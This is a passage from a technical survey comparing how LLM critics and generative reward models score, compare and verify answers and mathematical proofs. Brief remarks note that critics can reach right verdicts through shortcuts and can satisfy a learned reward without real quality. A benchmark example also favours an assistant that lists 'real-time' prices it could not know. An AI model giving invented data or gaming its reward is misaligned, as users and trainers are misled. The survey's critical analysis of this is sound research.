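| RewardBench, reasoning | 89.8–92.0% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| RewardBench, safety | 52.3–75.7% | 89.3% | 88.5% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.8–68.3% | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| PPE Correctness | 64.8–66.7% | 60.3% | 63.0% |
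| RMB | 57.9–58.2% | 69.5% | 68.8% |

In every row, filtering moves the result toward the scalar models' result, improving it where they are stronger than the critic and slightly lowering it where they are weaker. With 32 critiques, though, the filter raised the RMB score a little, and some of the separate correctness tasks don't fit the pattern either. One could test whether the meta reward model uses the critiques by giving it only the question, the answers and the scores. If it filtered just as well, adding an ordinary scalar score to the vote might achieve the same result with less compute.

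### Problems that the critic cannot solve

PPE Correctness combines MATH and GPQA with three other tasks. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, MBPP-Plus asks for short programs, and IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. In the last column, the critic sees the correct answer along with the answers it has to grade:

| Task | One greedy critique | 32 votes | 32 critiques, best 16 counted | One greedy critique with correct answer |
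|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 64.8% | 65.5% | 68.1% | 98.2% |
| MATH | 68.8% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| GPQA | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 99.8% |
| MBPP-Plus | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.8% | 86.6% |
| IFEval | 59.8% | 61.0% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| All five | 59.8% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 91.6% |

On programs, the critic does no better than guessing, even with 32 votes. The two scalar models reach 63% and 69% on the same items, so the better program is often recognisable. If the filter simply reproduced a scalar model's ranking, it should have helped here, but it added only 0.9 points. Perhaps the 32 critiques mostly give the same wrong ranking, so the filter has no correct one to choose. On IFEval, by contrast, the filter raised accuracy to 70.4%, above both scalar models (62.9% and 66.0%). This suggests that it does use the critiques, at least when they contain something as concrete as a word count. IFEval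 also accounts for about two-thirds of the filter's total gain on PPE Correctness.

Giving the critic the correct answer raises accuracy by 31.8 points, while voting over 32 critiques raises it by 0.6. Most of the critic's mistakes on these tasks are therefore shared error, because the critic does not know the solution and sampling another critique does not supply it. The result also shows that the critic can use the scoring scale properly once it has the solution.

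It is weaker evidence of the critic's practical value, because a short program can grade multiple-choice questions with known answers, and a developer who has the correct answers seldom needs a critic. Reference answers are more useful for free-form results that a program cannot easily compare. They help least on IFEval, where many different answers can satisfy the same instruction.

Liu and colleagues also read ten wrongly judged items from each benchmark. The critic usually erred because an answer was too complex for it or required expert knowledge, counting or pattern matching. The principles were mostly sound, though their weights sometimes led to the wrong score.

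In a few cases, the human reader disagreed with the benchmark's label. One of the printed failures may be another such case. A user complains that the assistant's cryptocurrency prices are wrong. In one answer, the assistant admits that it has no access to current prices and explains where to find them. In the other, it lists new "real-time" prices. The benchmark labels the second answer as better. The critic preferred the first, by 7 to 5, but also praised the second for accurate prices, which it had no way to check, even with more votes.

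### Single answers

The gains reported above all come from benchmarks where DeepSeek-GRM is given at least two answers together. It grades single answers only on ReaLMistake, where eight votes raised its ROC-AUC from 72.2% to 74.4%, about level with GPT-4o. The scalar model scored 69.3%.

The 72.2% comes from greedy decoding, so voting gained 2.2 points on the fairer baseline, three times as much as on the ranking benchmarks. One reason may be that a critique of two answers is often strict or lenient with both, and this part of the sampling error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If E is the standard deviation of the sampling error in each score and ρ the correlation between the two errors, the gap between the scores has a sampling variance of

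2E²(1 − ρ).

When two responses are scored in separate critiques, the errors in their scores are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and the difference between the scores has variance 2E², where E is the standard deviation of each score's error. With ρ = 0.5, the variance would be half as large. A strictly pointwise critic therefore starts with more error that averaging over several critiques can remove.

Ties between whole-number scores may also contribute. The critic was trained to score single answers only as 0 or 1, but Liu and colleagues tested it on a scale from 1 to 10, and the unfamiliar scale could make single scores noisier. All of these explanations are plausible, and one benchmark cannot separate them.

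### Tests and criticism from 2026

*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) tested the smaller version of the critic, DeepSeek-GRM-16B, on five benchmarks, where it averaged 65.2%. A newer critic fine-tuned on only 9,000 examples averaged 73.3%, rising to 76.9% after reinforcement learning on 21,000 more, and the paper's own method reached 79.4%. Much of this gap may come from the underlying models, because DeepSeek-GRM-16B is built on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model from 2024. The amounts of training data are also not directly comparable, since most of DeepSeek-GRM's 1.25 million first-stage examples taught it to follow instructions in general. These results are a reason to doubt that the 2025 critic is still competitive, but they have little bearing on whether summing votes or filtering critiques works.

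Another objection is that the reward of +1 or −1 depends only on the ranking. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) argues that critics trained this way learn shortcuts and can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. It instead rewards a critique only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. This raised rationale consistency, the paper's measure of whether the reasons hold up, from 25% to 37%. The labels for DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model have the same weakness. With two answers, a guessed ranking is right about half the time, and each critique with a lucky guess enters the training data labeled as good.

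*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also evaluates more than the critic's verdict. It uses a small language model to measure how much the critic's text overlaps with critiques that people wrote. Its meta reward model is a copy of the critic with a scalar output, and it continues to learn while the critic trains. This second model helps train the critic, whereas the one in DeepSeek-GRM only selects among finished critiques.

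*ConsistRM* (2026) says DeepSeek-GRM inspired later critics of this type, but criticizes them all for needing labelled data and several training stages. It instead trains the critic on the agreement between the critic's own samples. This removes the need for labels, but on tasks like MBPP-Plus, where DeepSeek-GRM's votes carry almost no information, this training could easily reinforce mistakes that most of the samples share.

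Hu and colleagues object to criteria written after the critic has read an answer, because the criteria may differ from one answer to the next. DeepSeek-GRM avoids this problem when it grades several answers in one critique, since the same principles apply to all of them, but not when it grades answers one at a time. Liu and colleagues had themselves suggested writing the principles in advance and storing them, mainly to save compute during reinforcement learning.

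*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* argues that long critiques take too much computation and that extended reasoning can lead a critic to overthink. Its model can either give a quick scalar score or reason in writing, and it reuses the computation from reading the question and answer when it switches from one to the other. DeepSeek-GRM with its filter also combines written critiques with a scalar model, but it runs two separate 27-billion-parameter networks for every critique.

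## J1: one critic trained both to score and to compare

DeepSeek-GRM normally reads all the answers to a question together, so its results are weak evidence of how well a critic grades one answer alone. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained one critic to score single answers and another to compare two, using the same starting models and the same 22,000 labelled pairs. With one judgement per item, the comparing critic did much better. Averaging 32 scores removed most of its lead.

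### Learning to score from pairs

None of the training labels came from people. About 17,000 of the prompts are real requests to chatbots, and 5,000 are MATH problems. To produce the worse answer to a chat request, a language model slightly altered the request and answered the altered version, so the answer missed the point of the original. For a MATH problem, the worse answer was one with a wrong final result. Each label therefore shows only which of two answers is better, without scoring either one.

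Scalar reward models learn from such pairs because both scores enter one loss and training can adjust each score directly. A critic's score is sampled text, so training cannot trace a loss back through the sampling. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a reward for the finished text.

J1 splits each pair into two separate prompts. The critic reads one answer, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. It then does the same for the other answer. If s⁺ is the score of the better answer and s⁻ the score of the worse one, both critiques receive the reward

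1 if s⁺ > s⁻, and 0 otherwise.

The critic never sees the two answers together. Only the reward depends on both.

Suppose the critic gives "91 is prime" a 4 and "91 is 7 times 13" a 9, so both critiques get a reward of 1. If the critic misses the divisor 7 when scoring the first answer and gives it a 9 as well, the scores tie and both critiques get a reward of 0, although the critique of the correct answer was sound. The reward for any one critique is therefore noisy, because it depends on a second critique that may be wrong.

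*PaTaRM* reduces this noise by comparing each score with an average. The critic writes n critiques of each answer. Let m⁺ and m⁻ be the mean scores of the better and the worse answer. The i-th critique of the better answer then earns

f(sᵢ⁺ − m⁻) if sᵢ⁺ > m⁻, and 0 otherwise,

and a critique of the worse answer earns f(m⁺ − sᵢ⁻) if its score is below m⁺. The function f can be constant or can pay more for a wider margin. A critique with formatting errors or no valid score incurs a penalty.

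In an invented example, four critiques score the better answer 8, 9, 5 and 8 (mean 7.5), and four score the worse answer 6, 4, 8 and 6 (mean 6). The critique that gave the better answer a 5 and the one that gave the worse answer an 8 get no reward, while the other six do. Under J1's rule, a sound critique that gave the better answer an 8 would get no reward if it happened to be paired with the mistaken 8.

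Both rules depend only on the order of the scores, or the gap between them, within one question. Adding two points to every score for a question would change none of the rewards, so this training does nothing to make a 7 on one question mean the same as a 7 on another. A developer who wants to accept every answer above a fixed score still has to check separately that scores are comparable across questions.

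The method produces useful scores. *PaTaRM* compares its critics with scalar reward models trained on the same data from the same base models. The 8-billion-parameter critic scored 78.7% on RM-Bench, against 70.3% for the scalar model and 71.0% for the base model without this training. On RewardBench, the scalar model scored higher, 86.3% to 84.3%.

The critic and the scalar model were also used to pick the best of eight answers on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the chosen answer with one from a fixed baseline model. With answers from the small Qwen3-4B, the win rate was 14.2% for a random choice, 14.7% for the scalar model's choice and 20.0% for the critic's. With answers from GPT-4o mini, the critic and the scalar model tied at 59.9%, two points above a random choice.

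### Order effects and ties

A critic that compares two answers may change its verdict when they swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues tried to prevent this in J1 by putting both orders of each pair in the same training batch. They also tested a reward that J1 receives only if its verdict is right in both orders. Order can't affect a critic that scores each answer separately, but such a critic can give both answers the same score.

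For the conference version of *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics built on Qwen3-32B, including one that learned both tasks. The results below are for PPE Correctness:

| Trained to | Used to | Right, each order | Right in both orders | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | Compare | 74.6%, 74.2% | 65.2% | 14.5% |
| Score | Score | – | 69.3% | 13.0% |
| Do both | Compare | 76.8%, 76.2% | 67.0% | 17.0% |
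| Do both | Score | – | 70.6% | 10.5% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that scoring does better if a verdict must hold in both orders, and comparing does better if the critic sees only one order. The second conclusion depends on how ties are counted, because the scoring critic's 69.3% treats every tie as an error. If a coin toss settled the ties, the scoring critic would be right on 69.3 + 6.5 = 75.8% of the pairs, slightly more than the comparing critic's 74.4% average over the two orders. For the critic trained on both tasks, the same calculation gives 75.9% for scoring and 76.5% for comparing. The two formats are therefore about equally accurate at this size.

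Training on both tasks raised the accuracy of comparisons by about two points. Scoring improved less than it appears to in the table. Ties fell by 2.5 points, but 1.3 of those points became right answers and 1.2 became wrong ones, about what breaking the ties at random would produce.

The jointly trained critic mostly gives scores between 8 and 10 whether it sees one answer or both, but the gap between the better and worse answers' scores is wider when it sees both. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute this to training, since the comparison task contrasts the two answers directly. When the critic scores them separately, the gap is narrow enough that a small error in one critique can close or reverse it.

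### What 32 judgements add

Narrow gaps and frequent ties leave more for averaging to improve. The 8B and 70B critics, built on Llama models, make it possible to test this in both formats. The comparing critic takes the majority of 32 verdicts, and the scoring critic ranks the answers by their mean over 32 scores:

| Critic | PPE human preferences, greedy | PPE human preferences, 32 votes | PPE Correctness, greedy | PPE Correctness, 32 votes |
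|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, comparing | 60.3% | 60.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| 8B, scoring | 54.9% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 60.7% |
| 70B, comparing | 66.3% | 67.0% | 72.9% | 73.7% |
| 70B, scoring | 50.6% | 65.1% | 65.0% | 74.8% |

Voting adds at most 2.7 points to J1's comparisons and between 5.2 and 14.5 points to its scoring. The scoring gains are much larger than the 0.7 points that eight votes added to DeepSeek-GRM, with both measured against greedy decoding.

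Ties probably account for a good part of this. A single score from the 70B critic picks the better answer on 50.6% of the human-preference items, about the same as guessing. If ties count as errors here too, ties on 29% of the items would be enough to explain the whole rise to 65.1%, because settling them at random would get half of them right. Whitehouse and colleagues do find that ties become rarer with more samples.

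On short programs, the gain is too large for that explanation. The 70B scoring critic picks the better program on MBPP-Plus 55.7% of the time with one sampled score and 81.9% with the mean of 32. Even if every pair it missed with one score had been a tie, breaking those ties at random would have raised it only to 77.9%. The comparing critic went from 66.0% to 66.5% on the same task. DeepSeek-GRM had stayed at 50% there with 32 votes, but the scoring critic's gain shows that this was not a general limit of voting on code. The scoring critic also finished 3.6 points ahead of the comparing critic on IFEval. On the other three tasks in PPE Correctness, the two 70B critics finished within 1.3 points of each other.

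The pattern fits the explanation suggested for DeepSeek-GRM, that separate critiques leave more sampling error for averaging to remove. The J1 results are better evidence for this than DeepSeek-GRM's one test on single answers, because J1's two formats share the same training pairs and base models.

For a single pair, voting by scores takes more tokens than voting by comparisons, because 32 votes require 64 critiques. Each critique is shorter, at 300 to 400 tokens for the 8B critic compared with about 500 for a comparison, because it doesn't weigh one answer against the other. At 350 tokens each, the 64 critiques total about 22,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for 32 comparisons.

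### Which format is easier to sway

Seeing both answers makes both real and irrelevant differences easier to notice. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured the effect of irrelevant differences on four open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded which answer each model preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. Then they had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the models to choose again.

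When the models compared the answers, the rewritten one won in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer from 1 to 7, it won in about 9%. The difference was similar for all four models and all three kinds of rewriting, and the larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

A second test used pairs of answers that a program had confirmed followed formatting instructions equally well. The models gave both answers the same score on 85% to 93% of the pairs. When comparing the two answers instead, they declared a tie on only 2% to 7% of the pairs, although the prompt allowed ties and told them to judge only the formatting.

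These results favour scoring, but less strongly than they appear to. In both tests the correct response is to leave the score unchanged, so a critic whose scores rarely change will look robust. Such a critic can also miss real differences, as J1 did when it often gave both answers in a pair the same score even though one was better. The models that Tripathi and colleagues tested also had no special training as critics, and a critic trained on pairs in both orders might be harder to distract.

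### The choice of scale

A critic that scores answers, unlike one that only compares them, needs a numerical scale, and several studies from 2026 find that the choice of scale affects the result. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded the same answers on 13 scales, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Kim and colleagues converted every score to a range of 0 to 100 and compared it with the same answer's score on the 0-to-5 scale. Across the other 12 scales, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20.

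Even an ordinary change of scale, from 0–5 to 0–10, lowered the average on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding chat prompts, from 97.4 to 93.3. Unusual scales had larger effects. A scale from 0.74 to 1.48 lowered the average to 89.9, and on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of the scores moved by more than 10 points. On tasks that call for judgement, such as grading an essay, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on tasks with a checkable answer.

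Part of this movement may be sampling error. Kim and colleagues used the range from 0.74 to 1.48 in two experiments. On Arena-Hard, 28.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points in one experiment and 13.8% in the other. Unless the experiments differed in some other way, repeating the same scale also changes the scores considerably.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compares model ratings with human ones. Ten recent models rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, on four scales and with three levels of detail in the prompt. Changing only the scale shifted a model's average rating by at most 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and over all the designs the average rating was only 0.11 points away from the human one. The choice of model mattered more than the scale or the prompt.

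On the scale from −3 to 3, toxicity ratings were 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. Longer prompts that defined each score reduced the error.

Finer scales did slightly better. The typical error for a sentence was 0.44 points with scales of 0–1 (to two decimals) and 0–100, and 0.55 with the two seven-step scales. Rounding could explain much of this difference. The human rating is an average over 10 or 15 people and usually falls between two whole numbers, so even a perfect judge would be off by about 0.25 points if it could give only whole numbers. Averaging several votes may give some of the same benefit without changing the scale.

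A shift in scores caused by the scale is an error shared by every vote, so adding votes does not remove it, and it can mislead anyone who compares average scores from two papers. A critic that compares two answers can also score them without losing accuracy. An 8B version of J1 that read two answers and scored both reached 59.7% on PPE Correctness, against 59.2% for the version that only named the winner.

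### Checklists against a direct choice

Replacing the single number with a list of yes-or-no questions can make separate scores steadier. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tried this with 14 decision models. These models return a probability for each possible reply to a fixed question. They write no critique, so they are not critics in the sense used here, but they allow a clean test of the format.

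In the direct version, the model chose between two answers, and Subramanian averaged its probabilities over both orders. In the checklist version, the model assessed one answer at a time against six general questions, on points such as correctness and completeness, and three to six more that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, had written for that prompt. Subramanian converted the probability for each question to log-odds and averaged these to get the answer's score.

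The checklist helped the weaker models most. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, four of them gained 8.1 to 17.2 points. On RewardBench 2, the accuracy of the weakest model, Kev-4B, rose from 57.3% to 71.0%. The five strongest models gained significantly in only one case, and the accuracy of the best of them fell from 87.0% to 84.7% on RewardBench 2, though a drop of that size could be chance.

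It is more likely that a weak model benefits from having a hard question split into easy ones, and from having Haiku choose those questions, than from avoiding order effects. Swapping the answers changed 38.6% of Kev-4B's verdicts on JudgeBench and only 8% to 13% of those of the strongest models, but the checklist gained Kev-4B just 1.7 points there. Subramanian did not give the same questions to models that saw both answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of scoring each answer alone.

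A reference answer helped more than a checklist when correctness mattered. GPT-5.6 wrote one short answer per prompt, and the decision models judged whether each of 16 candidate answers agreed with it. The candidate they ranked highest was correct on 87% to 93% of the prompts, compared with 79% for the best checklist. A reference answer suits separate scoring particularly well because the developer pays for it once and uses it for all 16 candidates. With the decision model Jev, the procedure cost about half a cent per prompt, one-sixteenth of what it cost to have GPT-5.6 score the candidates with reasoning.

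### The number of calls

For n answers, scoring takes n calls to the critic. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or n(n − 1) if the critic sees each pair in both orders. For 16 answers, that gives:

| Method | One judgement each | Eight votes each |
|---|---|---|
| Score every answer | 16 | 128 |
| Compare every pair in one order | 120 | 960 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 240 | 1,920 |

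Scoring and comparing three answers take the same number of judgments if each pair appears in only one order. With more answers, scoring takes fewer, and the gap grows with every answer added. At the lengths of J1's critiques, 128 scores take about 45,000 tokens and 1,920 comparisons take 960,000. The critic also has to read two answers for each comparison, but only one for each score.

The table is a little unfair to pairwise comparison, because each answer appears in 15 pairs and so gets 15 verdicts even without repeated votes. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of calls. For example, 240 calls are enough to compare every pair once in both orders or to score every answer 15 times. Whitehouse and colleagues did not run this test, but the large gains from averaging J1's scores suggest that 15 scores per answer would be hard to beat.

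Some methods need fewer comparisons. A knockout tournament finds a winner among 16 answers in 15 comparisons, and standard sorting ranks them all in at most 49. But one wrong verdict can knock out the best answer, and sorting can fail when a critic prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, which Tripathi and colleagues note sometimes happens. Taking eight votes in each order would make the knockout more reliable, but it would then need 240 calls, nearly twice as many as scoring all 16 answers eight times.

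## DeepSeekMath-V2: grading proofs with many critiques and checking the critiques

A mathematical proof is wrong if even one step is false, but its average score can still be high if four critiques point to that step and 60 report no problem. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes DeepSeek's system for dealing with this problem. One model both writes proofs and criticises them, and in its hardest tests it criticises each proof 64 times. When the system labels proofs for training, a few critiques are enough to give a proof a low grade if further checks confirm the faults they report.

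### Three grades

The critic reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It describes any faults in the proof and then gives it one of three grades. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. A proof that relies on a published result must also prove that result.

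For training data, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and faulty. Mathematicians then graded a sample. If their grade is s and the critic's is s′, the critic receives the reward

1 − |s′ − s|,

or nothing if its output has the wrong format. A grade of 0.5 for a proof that deserves 0 therefore earns half the reward. DeepSeek-GRM and J1 learned from pairs mainly to put answers in the right order, whereas this reward gives each grade a fixed meaning. That suits a critic that has to accept or reject a single proof.

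### The right grade with an invented fault

This reward depends only on the grade. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero. A critic that overlooks the division, objects to a valid use of induction and gives a 0 still earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues saw that training could reinforce such critiques, which would mislead anyone trying to repair the proof.

They therefore had mathematicians grade the critiques as well, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. On these grades they trained a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the critique, lists what is wrong with the critique and scores it. (The meta reward model in DeepSeek-GRM learned only whether a critique ranked the answers correctly.) They then continued training the critic with the reward

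(1 − |s′ − s|) × critique quality,

where the meta-verifier supplies the quality score. A right grade with worthless reasons now earns nothing. The critic also trained on the mathematicians' grades of critiques, so the finished model can both grade proofs and check critiques.

The extra training raised the average quality of critiques on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier. The meta-verifier also supplied the training reward, so part of the rise may come from critiques that happen to satisfy it. Grades from mathematicians before and after the training would be better evidence. The accuracy of the critic's own grades for the proofs stayed the same.

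### Labelling proofs automatically

As the model wrote better proofs, their errors became subtler and mathematicians needed longer to grade them. Shao and colleagues noticed that additional critiques made it more likely that at least one would catch a real fault, and that checking a reported fault is easier than finding it. They turned this into a labelling procedure:

1. The critic writes n independent critiques of the proof.
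2. For every critique with a grade of 0 or 0.5, the model writes m checks. The critique is valid if a majority of the checks confirm its findings.
3. If at least k critiques with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade. If no critique reports a valid fault, the proof gets 1. Otherwise the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

In an invented example with n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, the problem is to prove that the product of any four consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 24. The proof reads: "One of the four numbers is divisible by 2, one by 3 and one by 4, so the product is divisible by 2 × 3 × 4 = 24."

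| Critiques | Grade | Reported fault | Checks that confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 | None | – |
| 6 | 0.5 | The proof omits the case where one number is 0 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 12 is divisible by 2, 3 and 4, but not by 24 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 | 0 | The number divisible by 2 may be the one divisible by 4 | 4 of 5 |

Critique 6 is invalid, since the case of 0 needs no separate treatment. Critiques 7 and 8 describe the same real gap. The lowest grade is 0 and two valid critiques support it, so the proof gets a 0. The mean of the eight grades is 0.69, and a majority vote would have given a 1. (The statement itself is true. Two of the four numbers are even and one of those is a multiple of 4, which together give a factor of 8.)

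If critique 7 had been the only one to find the gap, the proof would have gone to the experts or been discarded. The same happens if one critique wrongly gives a 0 while several others report a valid minor fault, because only the critiques that give the lowest grade can count toward a low label.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human graders. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give an agreement rate. The labels can teach the critic to reliably find faults that it previously found in only two of eight critiques. But if all the critiques miss a fault, the proof gets a 1, and training then rewards the critic for missing it again.

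### One valid fault against the average

A calculation with invented rates shows what the extra checks are for. Suppose each critique of a faulty proof finds the fault with a probability of 10%, and each critique of a sound proof invents one with a probability of 2%. Any reported fault sinks the proof. Suppose also that checking removes 90% of the invented faults and confirms 90% of the real ones. If all critiques are independent, the shares of proofs accepted are:

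| Critiques | Sound proofs, no checks | Faulty proofs, no checks | Sound proofs, with checks | Faulty proofs, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 99.8% | 91% |
| 8 | 85% | 43% | 98% | 47% |
| 64 | 27% | 0.1% | 88% | 0.2% |

Grading with 64 unchecked critiques catches almost every faulty proof but also rejects nearly three-quarters of the sound ones. Checking the critiques reduces the share of sound proofs rejected to 12%, while still catching about as many faulty ones. A majority vote over 64 critiques would accept almost every proof, whether sound or faulty.

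Averaging works better for ranking proofs than for deciding whether to accept them. The sound proof has an expected average of 0.98 and the faulty one 0.90, and with 64 critiques each, the sound one would rank higher more than 95% of the time. Acceptance requires a pass mark, which is hard to set. Any mark well below 0.90 lets both proofs through, and requiring unanimity is the same as setting the mark at 1.

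A majority vote over a few critiques can be worse than a single critique. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three sampled GPT-5.5 verdicts pass it. At the rates above, that rule would accept 97% of faulty proofs, compared with 90% for one critique. The rule makes sense only if each verdict finds most real faults. It then protects sound proofs from an occasional false alarm.

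### Sixty-four critiques per proof

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues use both averaging and unanimity. The model writes 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. In every round, the system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and selects eight critiques of each, preferably ones that report a fault. The model then writes one revised proof for each pair of proof and critique. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 critiques, or after 16 rounds.

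The first set of proofs takes 4,096 critiques. Each round produces 512 revised proofs, which would take another 32,768 critiques at 64 per proof. A search that runs for all 16 rounds could therefore need over half a million critiques for one problem.

Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs:

| Competition | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
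| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12, and the last with minor errors | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. On the problems the model fully solved, its proof had passed all 64 critiques. On the others, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. Passing all 64 critiques was therefore a good sign of correctness here, though on only 24 problems. We also can't tell from these results how much the critiques contributed, because the search wrote and revised far more proofs than a single attempt would.

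DeepSeekMath-V2 also scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, with one attempt per proof, but this comparison deserves less weight. The grades came from a majority vote over eight critiques by DeepSeek's own critic, and DeepSeek had trained its proof writer, but not the other two models, to score well with that critic.

### How many sound proofs a strict rule rejects

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, tested the strict rule, under which a proof fails if any one critique reports an error, without separately checking the critiques. In their experiments, majority voting had almost no effect on accuracy, while the strict rule kept improving it as they added critiques. Their explanation is that only a few critiques find the critical mistake, so the others outvote them. (Shi and Jin's method for selecting answers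 is also called pessimistic verification but works differently.)

They also tried a progressive version. The critic reads the whole proof once, then examines each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. The table compares this version, with up to seven checks, with 12 critiques of the whole proof. The score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected:

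| Critic | Method | Score | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One critique | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 critiques | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One critique | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 critiques | 0.77 | 40,666 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.005 |

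Progressive checking scores about the same as 12 full critiques while using between a fifth and a third as many tokens. These counts include input tokens, converted to output tokens according to price.

These scores put an upper limit on the share of correct proofs the rule rejected. A score of 0.87 means that GPT-5-mini accepted at least 0.87/(2 − 0.87) = 77% of correct proofs, even if its 12 critiques caught every wrong one, so it rejected at most 23%. For Qwen the limit is 37%. If each of the 12 critiques independently raised a false alarm at an assumed rate of 5%, they would reject 46% of correct proofs, twice the limit for GPT-5-mini. Its false alarms must be rarer than that or fall repeatedly on the same proofs. Huang and colleagues report that with progressive checks, most models caught significantly more wrong proofs and accepted slightly fewer correct ones, with larger losses for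 weaker models.

Some of these rejections may be right. Huang and colleagues read a sample in which the critic had rejected a proof that the human label called correct:

| Critic | Critical error that the label missed | Minor error | No real error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 13 | 15 |

They conclude that most false rejections by the stronger models come from mistakes in the labels. The counts support a weaker claim, since fewer than half of the rejections by either GPT model identified a critical error. The critic was instructed to accept proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws, so rejections for such flaws are still errors. Almost all of the small Qwen model's rejections were unfounded, so a strict rule without checking the critiques works poorly for it.

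In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), judging proofs step by step led GPT-OSS-120B to reject most of the correct ones. The model judged 429 competition proofs, either as a whole or step by step, and in the second case accepted a proof only if every step passed. Judging step by step raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 74% to 89%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 78.5% to 36.4%. A false-alarm rate of 5% per step would be enough to reject nearly two-thirds of correct proofs with 20 steps.

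The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the voting rule. On another set of 204 proofs, the same model graded each proof by a majority of five verdicts, using two different prompts. With one prompt, it accepted 99% of the correct proofs, but fewer than half of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the other, which demanded rigorous justification of every step, it accepted only 45% of the correct proofs, but 94% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

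Mahdavi and colleagues also had the model compare several critiques of a proof and keep the best one, which is another way to judge critiques by their content. Averaged over many repetitions, this raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 46% to 54%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 99% to 91%. It did not help choose the best of several proofs, where a relative ranking is enough and a false alarm matters less.

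No rule for combining critiques helps if all of them miss the error. In a test by Mahdavi and colleagues, GPT-5 passed 7 of 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems, although all 48 contained critical errors. Taking the majority of five verdicts did not correct this. They did not report whether rejecting a proof after a single dissenting verdict would have caught the seven.

Two studies describe false alarms that are likely to recur. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) separates two kinds. In one, the critic rejects a valid proof for omitting a routine step. In the other, it rejects a proof for using a different but equivalent definition, such as one that builds a collection of sets from closed intervals instead of open ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a small test with 21 proofs, reports that models often mistake a field's harmless notation for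 an error. If the same model checks the critique, it may repeat the mistake and confirm the supposed error.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents for open mathematical problems. On one problem, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, but human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. On another, a critic that had followed the earlier drafts accepted seven versions of an incomplete solution, while a fresh critic without that history rejected all seven. Repeated critiques are more useful if each is written without access to the earlier ones.

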